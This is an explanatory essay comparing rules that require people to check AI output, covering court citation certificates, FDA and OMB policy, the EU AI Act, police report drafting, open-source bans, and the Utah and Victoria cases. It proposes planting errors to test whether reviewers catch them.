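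Under the rule, lawyers and people representing themselves may use AI, but they must certify that a person has confirmed that every cited source exists, that the quotations and citations are accurate, and that the decisions support the arguments. For the page with ten citations described earlier, this checking takes more than an hour, but someone could skip it and sign the certificate in seconds.

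If a filing breaks the rule, the court can disregard an argument, strike the document, dismiss the appeal or uphold the decision under appeal. It can also impose fines, make the offender pay the other side's legal fees, and begin disciplinary proceedings that may end a lawyer's right to appear before it. The court can penalise the lawyer, the client or both, so a client could lose an appeal because the lawyer skipped a check.

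Lawyers already had a duty to check their filings. The court proposed the rule because some were still not checking AI-generated material, its clerk, Chris Wolpert, told Reuters, according to InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026). The Fifth Circuit, in New Orleans, dropped a similar plan in 2024 after lawyers objected that existing rules were enough.

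The Tenth Circuit could already punish fake citations. In *Moore v. City of Del City* (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit, 2025), the court found that a woman representing herself had cited eleven cases that did not exist and misdescribed two others. It ordered her to supply the eleven cases or explain how they got into her brief, and to identify the AI tools, prompts and outputs she had used. She replied more than two weeks late. The court ended her appeal, and its alternative ground for doing so was dismissal as a sanction. The new rule therefore adds little to the court's power to punish. Its main benefit may be making filers think about the check before they sign.

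Florida's rule applies whether or not anyone used AI. The Supreme Court of Florida's *In re* (2026) amended the state's court rules so that, from June 15, 2026, anyone who signs a filing represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". A judge who finds an invented case does not have to establish where it came from. In the Tenth Circuit, by contrast, a lawyer can avoid certifying anything by hiding the use of AI, though the older duties still apply.

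Florida's rule also covers honest mistakes. Signers vouch for the grounds of a filing only to the best of their "knowledge, information, and belief", but the new clause on authorities has no such qualification. A lawyer who sincerely believed a fake case was real has still made a false representation. The judge must hear the signer before imposing a penalty, and can decide not to impose one. Possible penalties range from a reprimand to dismissal of the case.

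The Florida rule may require less checking than the Tenth Circuit's. It plainly covers invented cases, but a real case cited with the correct name, page and date could count as "accurately cited" even if it does not support the argument. The Tenth Circuit's rule explicitly covers that error.

Several of Florida's local courts had issued their own orders on AI, which set different requirements for disclosing its use and certifying accuracy. The state's supreme court called these orders reasonable but then barred local courts from imposing such requirements, because lawyers working across the state faced differing rules. Federal trial judges can still set different requirements. One judge's order, the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Standing Order Regarding AI Certification*, requires a certificate signed by everyone who helped draft a filing. A person must have reviewed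 any wording that AI drafted, even if someone edited it later.

The Colorado order lets "the filer or another human" do the review, so a lawyer could delegate it. Reason's *AI-Generated Briefing Must Be Cite-Checked by Lawyer, Not Just a Paralegal* (2026) describes a stricter position, that a lawyer must check the citations. The difference matters most for the slower checks, because a paralegal can look up a case as well as a lawyer can but may be less able to judge whether it supports the argument.

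Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports that the state's judges require filers to independently verify evidence produced by generative AI as well as citations and legal authorities, and that violations can end a case. Evidence may be harder to verify than a citation, since no public database lists every genuine photograph or invoice.

Nobody has shown that these rules reduce errors, and simply counting cases before and after a rule will not show whether it worked. Fake citations were already becoming less common before the Tenth Circuit acted. Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, reports that Charlotin attributes the decline to greater awareness as well as better models. If cases fall by a fifth in 2027 both in the Tenth Circuit and everywhere else, the rule probably had no effect. The count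 could also rise because judges are checking more closely.

A court could get better evidence by checking a random sample of filings from before and after the rule. Checking 300 filings with 20 citations each would take 50 hours at half a minute per lookup, but it would detect only invented cases. Checking whether real cases support the argument would take about 600 hours at the earlier rate of six minutes per citation, so a court would probably want a smaller sample.

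### Software that advises doctors

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software according to whether a doctor can check its advice. Under a 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, software that supports clinical decisions escapes regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as heart tracings.
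- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It supports or gives recommendations to health professionals, not to patients.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these criteria. The version of January 29, 2026 replaced one issued on January 6. To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers state who the software is for, what information it needs, how it works, what data it relies on and how it performed in clinical studies. The software should also point out missing or unexpected information for each patient. The guidance is not binding, so developers may use other methods to meet the law's criteria, which are binding.

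Software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails the fourth criterion, however well the developer documents it, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. The FDA also cites automation bias, which may lead a doctor to follow bad advice or fail to act because the software gave no prompt. It notes that this bias gets worse when people have to act urgently.

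The guidance applies this distinction to similar products. The FDA focuses its oversight on software that recommends conservative treatment or a surgeon for acute back pain after an injury, when the patient may need treatment at once, but not on software that makes such recommendations for chronic low back pain. Likewise, it treats a live prediction meant to trigger emergency care differently from an estimate of the risk of death within a year of a lung transplant.

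Many decisions fall between these examples. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA moved the time limit from the third criterion to the fourth but still did not define "time critical". A doctor who has an hour to decide on antibiotics could read a short explanation but not the studies behind it. A developer could reasonably argue either way about software for that decision.

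Software that fails a criterion counts as a medical device, and the developer may have to obtain FDA clearance or approval before selling it. In effect, when doctors cannot check each recommendation, the FDA examines the software as a whole. Validating the software instead of verifying each output is sensible, provided the examination is more demanding than the clearances without clinical trials that Babic and colleagues described.

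The fourth criterion is also about whether doctors *can* review a recommendation, which is a weaker test than whether they catch the wrong ones. The doctors in Biro and colleagues' study missed most of the serious errors even in messages written in plain English. The FDA's guidance mentions usability testing only as something developers may need "in some cases". Planting wrong recommendations would test more directly whether doctors catch them.

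The FDA is generally moving towards less regulation. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, report that its commissioner presented the January revisions as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The FDA made the revisions without asking for public comment, which they call unusual for changes of this size.

### US federal agencies

In a 2025 memo, M-25-21, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) gave federal agencies 365 days to put minimum safeguards in place for "high-impact" AI. Agencies must safely stop using any high-impact AI that does not comply. The rule does not apply to the intelligence agencies.

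AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. It can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so an agency cannot avoid the label just by having an official make the final decision. This avoids one of the problems Green identified, because nominal oversight does not excuse an agency from testing the tool.

The agency must test the system under realistic conditions before using it. If a vendor will not share the code, the agency can send the system questions and examine the answers. The agency must also write an impact assessment that compares the system with the existing process, and have someone who did not help develop the system review it. A named official then signs to accept the risk. After launch, the agency must monitor the system, train and assess the staff who use it, and give people a timely human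 review and a chance to appeal where appropriate.

The memo allows two main exceptions. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard if it would make people less safe overall or seriously obstruct critical work. The officer must renew the waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. Small, short pilots are also exempt, but agencies should let people opt out where possible. The pilot exemption lets an agency collect evidence about a tool before committing to it.

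OMB's AI risk management deadline passed on April 3, 2026. FedScoop's *OMB’s AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies* reports on a survey of 28 agencies. Some had met the requirements, including NASA, the Department of Labor and the Department of Veterans Affairs. Others were still working on them, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline entirely.

According to FedScoop, the Department of Energy had two deployed high-impact uses, Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365, both at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. It reclassified both as not high-impact, which exempted them from the safeguards. The National Science Foundation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Small Business Administration listed no high-impact uses.

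The new labels may be correct, since an assistant that drafts emails is hardly a principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights. But the agency chooses the label itself, avoids the work of complying if it decides a use is not high-impact, and knows more about the system than any outsider. The memo limits this conflict of interest by presuming that certain uses are high-impact. An agency that disagrees must document its reasons and publish a summary.

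These reports show whether agencies followed the procedure, not whether they made fewer mistakes. The memo sets no maximum error rate, so the agency in the earlier example, which wrongly denies 1 percent of benefit claims, could complete every step and keep using the AI. It would at least have to compare the AI with its existing process, which might show that staff had been wrongly denying 2 percent. To find out whether the rule works, OMB could collect these comparisons and count how many systems agencies had repaired or switched off because of them.

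### Banks

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance that was for many years US bank supervisors' main document on this problem. It covered the mathematical models that banks use to set prices, grant loans and estimate losses. Its central idea was "effective challenge", critical analysis by people who understand a model, are independent enough to criticise it, and have enough influence to get it changed.

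Under that guidance, a bank should examine whether a model's design makes sense, monitor the model in use, and compare its predictions with what happened. Supervisors could criticise a bank that did not do this and press it to make changes.

Comparing predictions with outcomes is the most useful part, and it works well for loans. If a model predicts that 2 percent of a group of borrowers will default and 4 percent do, the bank knows something is wrong. But the bank learns less about the applicants it rejected, just as a court learns less about defendants it detains. The method is also hard to use on an AI-written memo, which may contain no prediction that anyone can later check.

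### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used to screen job applicants or assess eligibility for public benefits. These systems must automatically log events as they operate, and the organisations that use them must generally keep the logs for at least six months. Providers must supply instructions that describe a system's accuracy and limits.

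The act requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to interpret the output, override it and stop the system. They should also remain aware of automation bias, which the act mentions specifically. When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, two people must generally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. The second check may add little if both people rely on the same blurred photograph.

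People affected by certain high-risk decisions can also ask for an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The explanation could help someone like the teacher who was rated on another class's results, if it includes the facts behind the decision.

The duties on logs, instructions and oversight were due to apply from August 2, 2026. An amendment agreed in 2026 postpones them to December 2, 2027 for most listed uses, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Breaches can cost a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms. Because of the delay, nobody can yet measure what the duties achieve.

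### AI-written police reports

Axon, which makes police body cameras, introduced Draft One in 2024. It drafts police reports from body-camera audio, and an officer edits and signs each draft. A report can influence whether prosecutors bring charges, and an officer may rely on it to remember the incident in court months later.

In 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported that Axon had designed Draft One not to keep the original draft. If a report says that a suspect reached for a weapon and the recording does not support this, a defence lawyer needs that draft to tell whether the AI invented the detail or the officer added it. Without it, the officer could blame the AI and nobody could check whether that was true.

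Officers have never had to keep every draft they typed themselves, and the recording is kept and is better evidence of what happened. This defence is reasonable when the recording settles the point, but weaker when the report describes something the camera did not capture, because the lawyer then needs to know whether the claim came from a witness or from software.

California's SB 524, in force since January 1, 2026, applies when a police officer uses AI to write all or part of an official report. The report must disclose this and name the program, and the officer must sign to confirm that they reviewed it. The department must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the AI and which recordings it drew on. Utah's 2025 law requires a disclaimer and an officer's certification that the report is accurate, but it does not require keeping the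 first draft.

Researchers could use stored drafts to count how often officers change what the AI wrote. They would also have to compare a sample of drafts and final reports with the recordings, because an edited draft can still contain a serious error.

Axon has also offered departments an optional setting that puts obvious mistakes into drafts, and officers must remove them before submitting the report. This tests whether an officer has read the draft at all, but an officer who deletes an absurd sentence may still miss a plausible one that attributes someone else's words to the suspect.

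### Open-source projects

The volunteers who maintain much of the world's open-source software can change what they pay for and what they accept, but they cannot fine anyone for wasting their time.

The maintainers of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet and runs on billions of devices, used to pay people who found security flaws in it. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, ended the payments at the end of January 2026 after the project received a large number of poor reports, many of them AI-written. Stenberg says more than 15 percent of reports used to describe a real flaw, but by 2025 fewer than 5 percent did. If a report takes two hours to check, the maintainers went from spending about 13 hours to find each real flaw to spending about 40.

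Without a reward, people have less reason to send reports they have not checked. The policy does not require detecting AI, since it applies equally to careless reports written by people. However, it could also discourage skilled researchers who need the income. After ending the payments, curl moved its security reports from the platform HackerOne to GitHub, then returned to HackerOne in March, still without paying for reports.

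Stenberg later wrote that junk reports had largely stopped and that curl was getting many good ones, mostly found with AI's help. Ending the payments may have contributed, but AI tools also became much better at finding flaws during those months. Projects that kept paying would make a useful comparison. The good reports also create work, because someone has to fix each flaw.

Some software projects have banned or restricted AI-generated contributions. Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, banned them in 2024, citing copyright, quality and ethical concerns. NetBSD, another operating system, began requiring written approval from its core developers for AI-generated code that year. In 2025 QEMU, which lets one computer imitate another, began refusing such code because contributors could not be sure they had the legal right to submit it. Better testing would not remove that objection,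 because code that works correctly can still be copied from someone else's program.

Projects cannot reliably detect AI-written code, so these bans depend largely on contributors' honesty. They still let maintainers quickly reject a change whose author admits using AI or plainly does not understand it. They also turn away good code, and will turn away more of it as the tools improve.

### What each rule requires

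| Rule | Main requirement | Does it test whether reviewers catch errors? |
|---|---|---|
| Tenth Circuit | A check by a person, with a certificate | No |
| Florida courts | A check, which the signature vouches for | No |
| FDA guidance | Reasons that a doctor can review; otherwise, regulation as a device | Only if the developer does suitable usability tests |
| OMB memo | Checks and records, with a ban on systems that do not comply | Partly; agencies must assess the staff who use the system |
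| 2011 bank guidance | Independent checks of the model | No, but it compares predictions with outcomes |
| EU AI Act | Records, human oversight and, for some decisions, reasons | No set test, though oversight must be effective |
| California police reports | A check and a record, including the first draft | No, but the drafts make later studies possible |
| curl | Neither a check nor a ban; it removed the reward for reports | No |
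| Gentoo | A ban | No |

None of these rules sets a minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch. A court can punish a lawyer whose fake citation is discovered, and an agency can show that it trained its staff, without anyone knowing how many errors reviewers miss. Draft One's setting that plants mistakes comes closest to measuring this directly, but police departments can leave it off. OMB could have agencies plant realistic errors when they assess their staff, since the memo already requires the assessment.

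## Deciding whether to restrict a tool

Since rules rarely say how many errors may get past a reviewer, a hospital, court, bank or agency has to set its own limit. It can do this in six steps:

1. Name the exact use and the worst loss that an error could credibly cause.
2. Work out what would reveal an error, and when.
3. Plant errors in a sample of outputs and count how many the reviewers catch.
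4. Compare the errors that would remain after review with those in current practice.
5. Decide whether the people affected have a right to reasons.
6. Choose a restriction, and write down what evidence would lift or tighten it.

Some uses need no test. If a bank employee asks an AI system for a meeting agenda, the worst credible loss is a few minutes, and colleagues will notice a mistake straight away. Planting errors to test whether they catch them would take more time than it could save.

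### What could go wrong, and who would notice

The use being approved has to be narrow, because a tool can be good at one task and bad at a similar one. One of the four models Ahuja tested got 93 percent of its answers right across six kinds of financial document work, but only 32 percent when it reconciled a closing balance with a list of transactions. A bank that approved this model for "financial documents" would also have approved it for reconciliation. Jarmak recommends giving AI agents more authority one class of action at a time, without treating success in one class as evidence about another.

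For a hospital, "discharge paperwork" is too broad a description of the tool's use. A better one is "drafting the summary of the hospital stay for adults leaving the general medical wards, which a doctor then edits and signs". The worst credible loss might be a stroke, if the summary leaves out a blood thinner and the patient's family doctor stops prescribing it.

The hospital would hear about some errors much sooner than others. A pharmacist may query a wrong dose the same day. If the summary omits an instruction to repeat a scan, nobody may notice until a tumour has grown, or trace the delay to the summary even then. A hospital that relied on complaints would therefore learn about some wrong doses but almost no omitted scan instructions.

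### Testing the reviewers and the current practice

Planted errors should resemble the tool's real ones and appear in reviewers' ordinary work. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, doctors who found AI summaries inaccurate complained more often of missing or confusing information than of invented facts. A test that contained only invented facts would provide little evidence of whether reviewers catch omissions.

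The hospital also has to measure how often its doctors make mistakes without AI. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* compared ward-round records for patients with acute poisoning. Doctors' records had 1.38 errors on average, while GPT-5.1's had 2.31 and DeepSeek's had 2.56. Most of the gap came from omissions. The doctors' records contained invented details about as often as the AI records did.

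Whether an AI tool appears to match human work can depend on the measure. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026), clinicians at a Dutch hospital compared 292 pairs of summaries without knowing which ones AI had written. The AI summaries were less complete but more concise, so both kinds had a median score of 14 out of 15. But both reviewers trusted 95.5 percent of the doctors' summaries and 85.3 percent of the AI's. Conciseness does not make up for a missing diagnosis, so a hospital should compare error rates, not average scores.

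The AI summaries in that study were unedited, but doctors who use the tool in practice must review and edit its drafts. The study therefore shows how good the drafts were, but not how many errors would remain after review. It also used GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

### Six restrictions

The table lists the main choices, roughly from lightest to strictest.

| Restriction | Example | What speaks for it | Main weakness |
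|---|---|---|---|
| Free use | Drafting a meeting agenda | Checking would cost more than the errors | Nobody may notice if the tool gets worse |
| Sampled checks | Sorting a court's incoming mail | A few checks show roughly how often the tool is wrong | Most errors outside the sample get through |
| Full check of every output | Discharge summaries | Every patient gets the benefit of a review | It is only as good as the reviewers |
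| Use only where results can be reversed | Holding a suspicious card payment until the customer confirms it | It limits the loss from errors that reviewers miss | Someone has to notice the error in time |
| Logged trial | Discharge summaries on one ward for three months | It produces evidence while exposing few people | It may be too small to reveal rare disasters |
| Ban | Reports on children at risk | It prevents harm when no check is good enough | It also loses the tool's benefits, and staff may use the tool secretly |

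An organisation can combine these. For example, a trial can include a full check of every output, and a bank can both check a sample of its payment holds and let customers reverse them.

Checking only the outputs the tool is least confident about would be a poor choice for summaries. When Ahuja's models summarised real financial filings, their stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating right statements from wrong ones.

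If people have a right to reasons that the tool cannot supply, an agency can use the tool for only part of the job. The tool could approve benefit claims automatically but send every likely refusal to an official, who would decide the claim and explain the decision. Claimants rarely need to contest an approval, but wrong approvals would still cost public money, so the agency should check a sample of approvals.

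### Discharge summaries: an illustration

Suppose a hospital wants AI to draft its discharge summaries. All the figures in this example are invented. The hospital finds consequential errors in 5 percent of the drafts. It then plants 200 errors in drafts that its doctors review on ordinary shifts. The doctors catch 120, a detection rate of 60 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 53 to 67 percent.

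The share of summaries that would still contain an error after review is

5% × (1 − 0.60) = 2%

or between about 1.7 and 2.3 percent, given the uncertainty in the detection rate. When the hospital audits summaries that doctors wrote without AI, it finds errors in 1.5 percent. To match that, reviewers would have to catch 70 percent of the errors in AI drafts, which is above the top of the interval. The hospital should not clear the tool.

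This does not prove that the tool is worse than the doctors. If the 1.5 percent comes from 15 errors in 1,000 summaries, the true rate could be between about 0.8 and 2.5 percent. But the hospital needs evidence that patients would be at least as safe with the tool, and it doesn't have any.

The hospital then has the software link each statement to the passage in the patient's record that supports it. In a second test with 200 new errors, doctors catch 160, or 80 percent. At that rate, 1 percent of summaries would contain an error after review, with a range of about 0.7 to 1.3 percent, so a limited trial is defensible.

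Links do not reveal omissions, and some facts that belong in a summary may not be in the patient's record. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026) found support in patients' earlier records for about 64 percent of the facts in AI discharge summaries but only 18.8 percent of those in doctors' summaries. The unsupported facts in doctors' summaries are not necessarily wrong, since doctors may add decisions they made at discharge or things the patient told them. But an AI system that sees only the record will leave such facts out. The second test is therefore convincing only if the planted errors include such omissions.

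The hospital could run the trial on one ward for three months, with a doctor checking every summary and the software saving every first draft. It should set the terms before the trial starts:

- The trial extends to a second ward if doctors still catch about 80 percent of newly planted errors at the end, when the tool is no longer a novelty.
- The ward goes back to writing summaries by hand if the detection rate falls below 70 percent or a missed error seriously harms a patient.
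- Permission ends after three months unless a named official renews it on the basis of the results.

Fresh planted errors are important because real errors are so rare that measuring their rate precisely would take a long time. If the hospital rechecked 1,000 signed summaries and found ten errors, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.8 percent.

### When some errors are much worse than others

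So far the example has treated all errors alike. If a serious error instead does $100,000 of harm on average and a minor one $200, the decision could change, as the table shows for 10,000 summaries.

| | Errors left | Serious errors | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current practice | 150 | 3 | $329,400 |
| AI with linked sources, if one remaining error in ten is serious | 100 | 10 | $1,018,000 |
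| AI without linked sources, if one remaining error in 200 is serious | 200 | 1 | $139,800 |

A hospital that counted only errors would make the wrong choice in both the second and third rows. In the second, the AI system leaves a third fewer errors than current practice but does about three times as much harm. In the third, it leaves a third more errors but does less than half the harm.

Published studies suggest that most errors are minor but some are not. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* found that individual errors in AI-written summaries of 100 emergency visits had little potential for harm on average. But one of the chart summaries that doctors criticised for inaccuracy described a patient's narrowed heart valve as "severe" when the record called it "moderate", which could lead to the wrong treatment.

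The hospital therefore needs to measure the detection rate for serious errors separately, and to plant enough of them to estimate it precisely. If only 20 of the 200 planted errors are serious and doctors catch 16, the rate is 80 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 56 to 94 percent. If 100 are serious and doctors catch 80, the interval narrows to about 71 to 87 percent.

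### How the procedure can fail

**Reviewers may sign without reading.** A detection rate of 60 percent could mean that every doctor catches 60 percent of errors, or that a quarter of the doctors catch none and the rest catch 80 percent. The hospital can tell which by looking at each doctor's results, since a doctor who normally catches 80 percent of errors will almost never miss ten in a row. Linked sources would not help doctors who never open them. Even careful reading is useless if a rejection has no effect. Jarmak warns that some systems record a reviewer's rejection but can still carry out the rejected action, so the hospital should test whether refusing to sign a summary stops it from going out.

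**Nobody may have measured current practice.** If managers in the example had guessed that 3 percent of doctors' own summaries contain errors, they would have approved the tool when 2 percent of summaries still had errors. If they had assumed that doctors make no mistakes, they would have rejected it even at 1 percent.

**A model update can invalidate the test.** At the Dutch hospital, the records software supplier chose and maintained the AI model, and the researchers could not replace it. Suppose an update to the model in the example halves the share of faulty drafts to 2.5 percent, but reviewers catch only 30 percent of the remaining errors because they are subtler. About 1.75 percent of summaries would then still contain an error after review, which is more than in current practice. A hospital should require the supplier to announce updates in advance, and repeat the test before accepting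 one.

**A trial can become permanent without its safeguards.** The UK's Home Office tested an AI tool that summarises interviews with asylum seekers. According to its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), specialists checked every summary and removed the 9 percent that were inaccurate or incomplete. Staff who used the remaining summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster, a saving of 32 percent, and a sample of their decisions was about as good as a comparison group's. Some staff said they saved little time because the summaries did not show where in the transcript the information came from. The evaluation recommended dealing with the tool's limitations before a full rollout.

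The tool went into operation on April 27, 2026. A member of Parliament asked how the Home Office kept faulty summaries from reaching caseworkers. In *Asylum*, the minister, Norris (2026), replied that caseworkers must read all the evidence and that the department regularly checks the quality of interviews and decisions. Norris added that it was setting out arrangements for evaluation and feedback, but did not mention specialists checking every summary. If the Home Office has dropped that check, the pilot's results do not show how well the tool works now.

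Keeping the check might cancel out the time the tool saves. The pilot's figures imply that staff without the tool took about 72 minutes to review a transcript. A specialist who read each transcript that carefully would spend about three times as much time as the tool saves.

### Lifting a restriction

Utah is testing whether to relax a restriction in stages. It has given the company Doctronic a temporary exemption from some state rules so that its AI system can renew existing prescriptions for 191 common drugs. The system cannot start a treatment, change one or renew controlled drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases:

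| Phase | Patients | What doctors check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month |

The agreement lasts 12 months, and either the state's AI office or the company can end it at any time. It lists measures for each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but not the scores the system must reach before the next phase begins.

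In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension. It argued that patients who keep renewing prescriptions without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a doctor still approved every renewal, and said that the system would have to prove safe in each phase before the next could begin. This is a good answer for the first phase, but the board's objection becomes stronger once renewals go out before a doctor sees them.

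Results from the first five months are encouraging but not enough to decide whether to move on. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that doctors agreed with 91 percent of the AI's recommendations to renew. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and in 97 percent of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. That is a lenient standard for safety, because if each doctor independently missed 30 percent of dangerous renewals, 51 percent of them would count as appropriate.

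The American College of Physicians argues that the rate at which doctors agree with the AI does not, on its own, show that the system is safe to use independently. Doctors who see the AI's recommendation may go along with it, so high agreement could reflect either good recommendations or careless review. Utah could tell which by planting unsafe renewals in the first phase, when a doctor's approval is still needed and the organisers could withdraw any that doctors approved.

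Utah's changes to the pilot in response to early data include removing one drug from the permitted list and adding outside validation of the company's figures, according to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*. Withdrawing one drug is often better than stopping a whole pilot, because the evidence against a tool may concern only one part of its use. The pilot was still in its first phase after seven months.

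The Australian state of Victoria started with a ban after a child protection worker used ChatGPT to help draft a report for a court deciding whether a child needed protection. The state's privacy regulator, OVIC, found that the AI-generated text contained inaccuracies that played down the risks to the child. The worker's department said the report had not changed any decision about the child.

OVIC's *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024) concluded that written guidance was not enough, partly because the department did not know how its staff used such tools. Almost 900 staff visited ChatGPT's website in the second half of 2023, but only ten replied when the department asked about their use. OVIC ordered the department to block ChatGPT and similar tools for child protection staff from November 5, 2024 to November 5, 2026, and to report roughly every six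 months on how well the blocks worked.

The department could apply to lift the blocks early if it had evidence of better safeguards. OVIC said any application would need "the highest standards of verifiable evidence", but did not specify a test or a score. The regular reports covered whether the ban worked but did not cover whether the tools had become safe enough to allow.

The duty to block the tools would also lapse on the order's end date, even if nobody had produced such evidence, though the department could keep the blocks voluntarily. In a high-stakes setting, permission to use a tool should end unless new evidence supports renewing it, and a ban should continue until the tool passes a stated test. But such a ban could last forever if nobody runs the test, and it would do harm if the tool had become better than current practice. The organisation should therefore set a date for the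 test, name the person who must run it, and publish the result.
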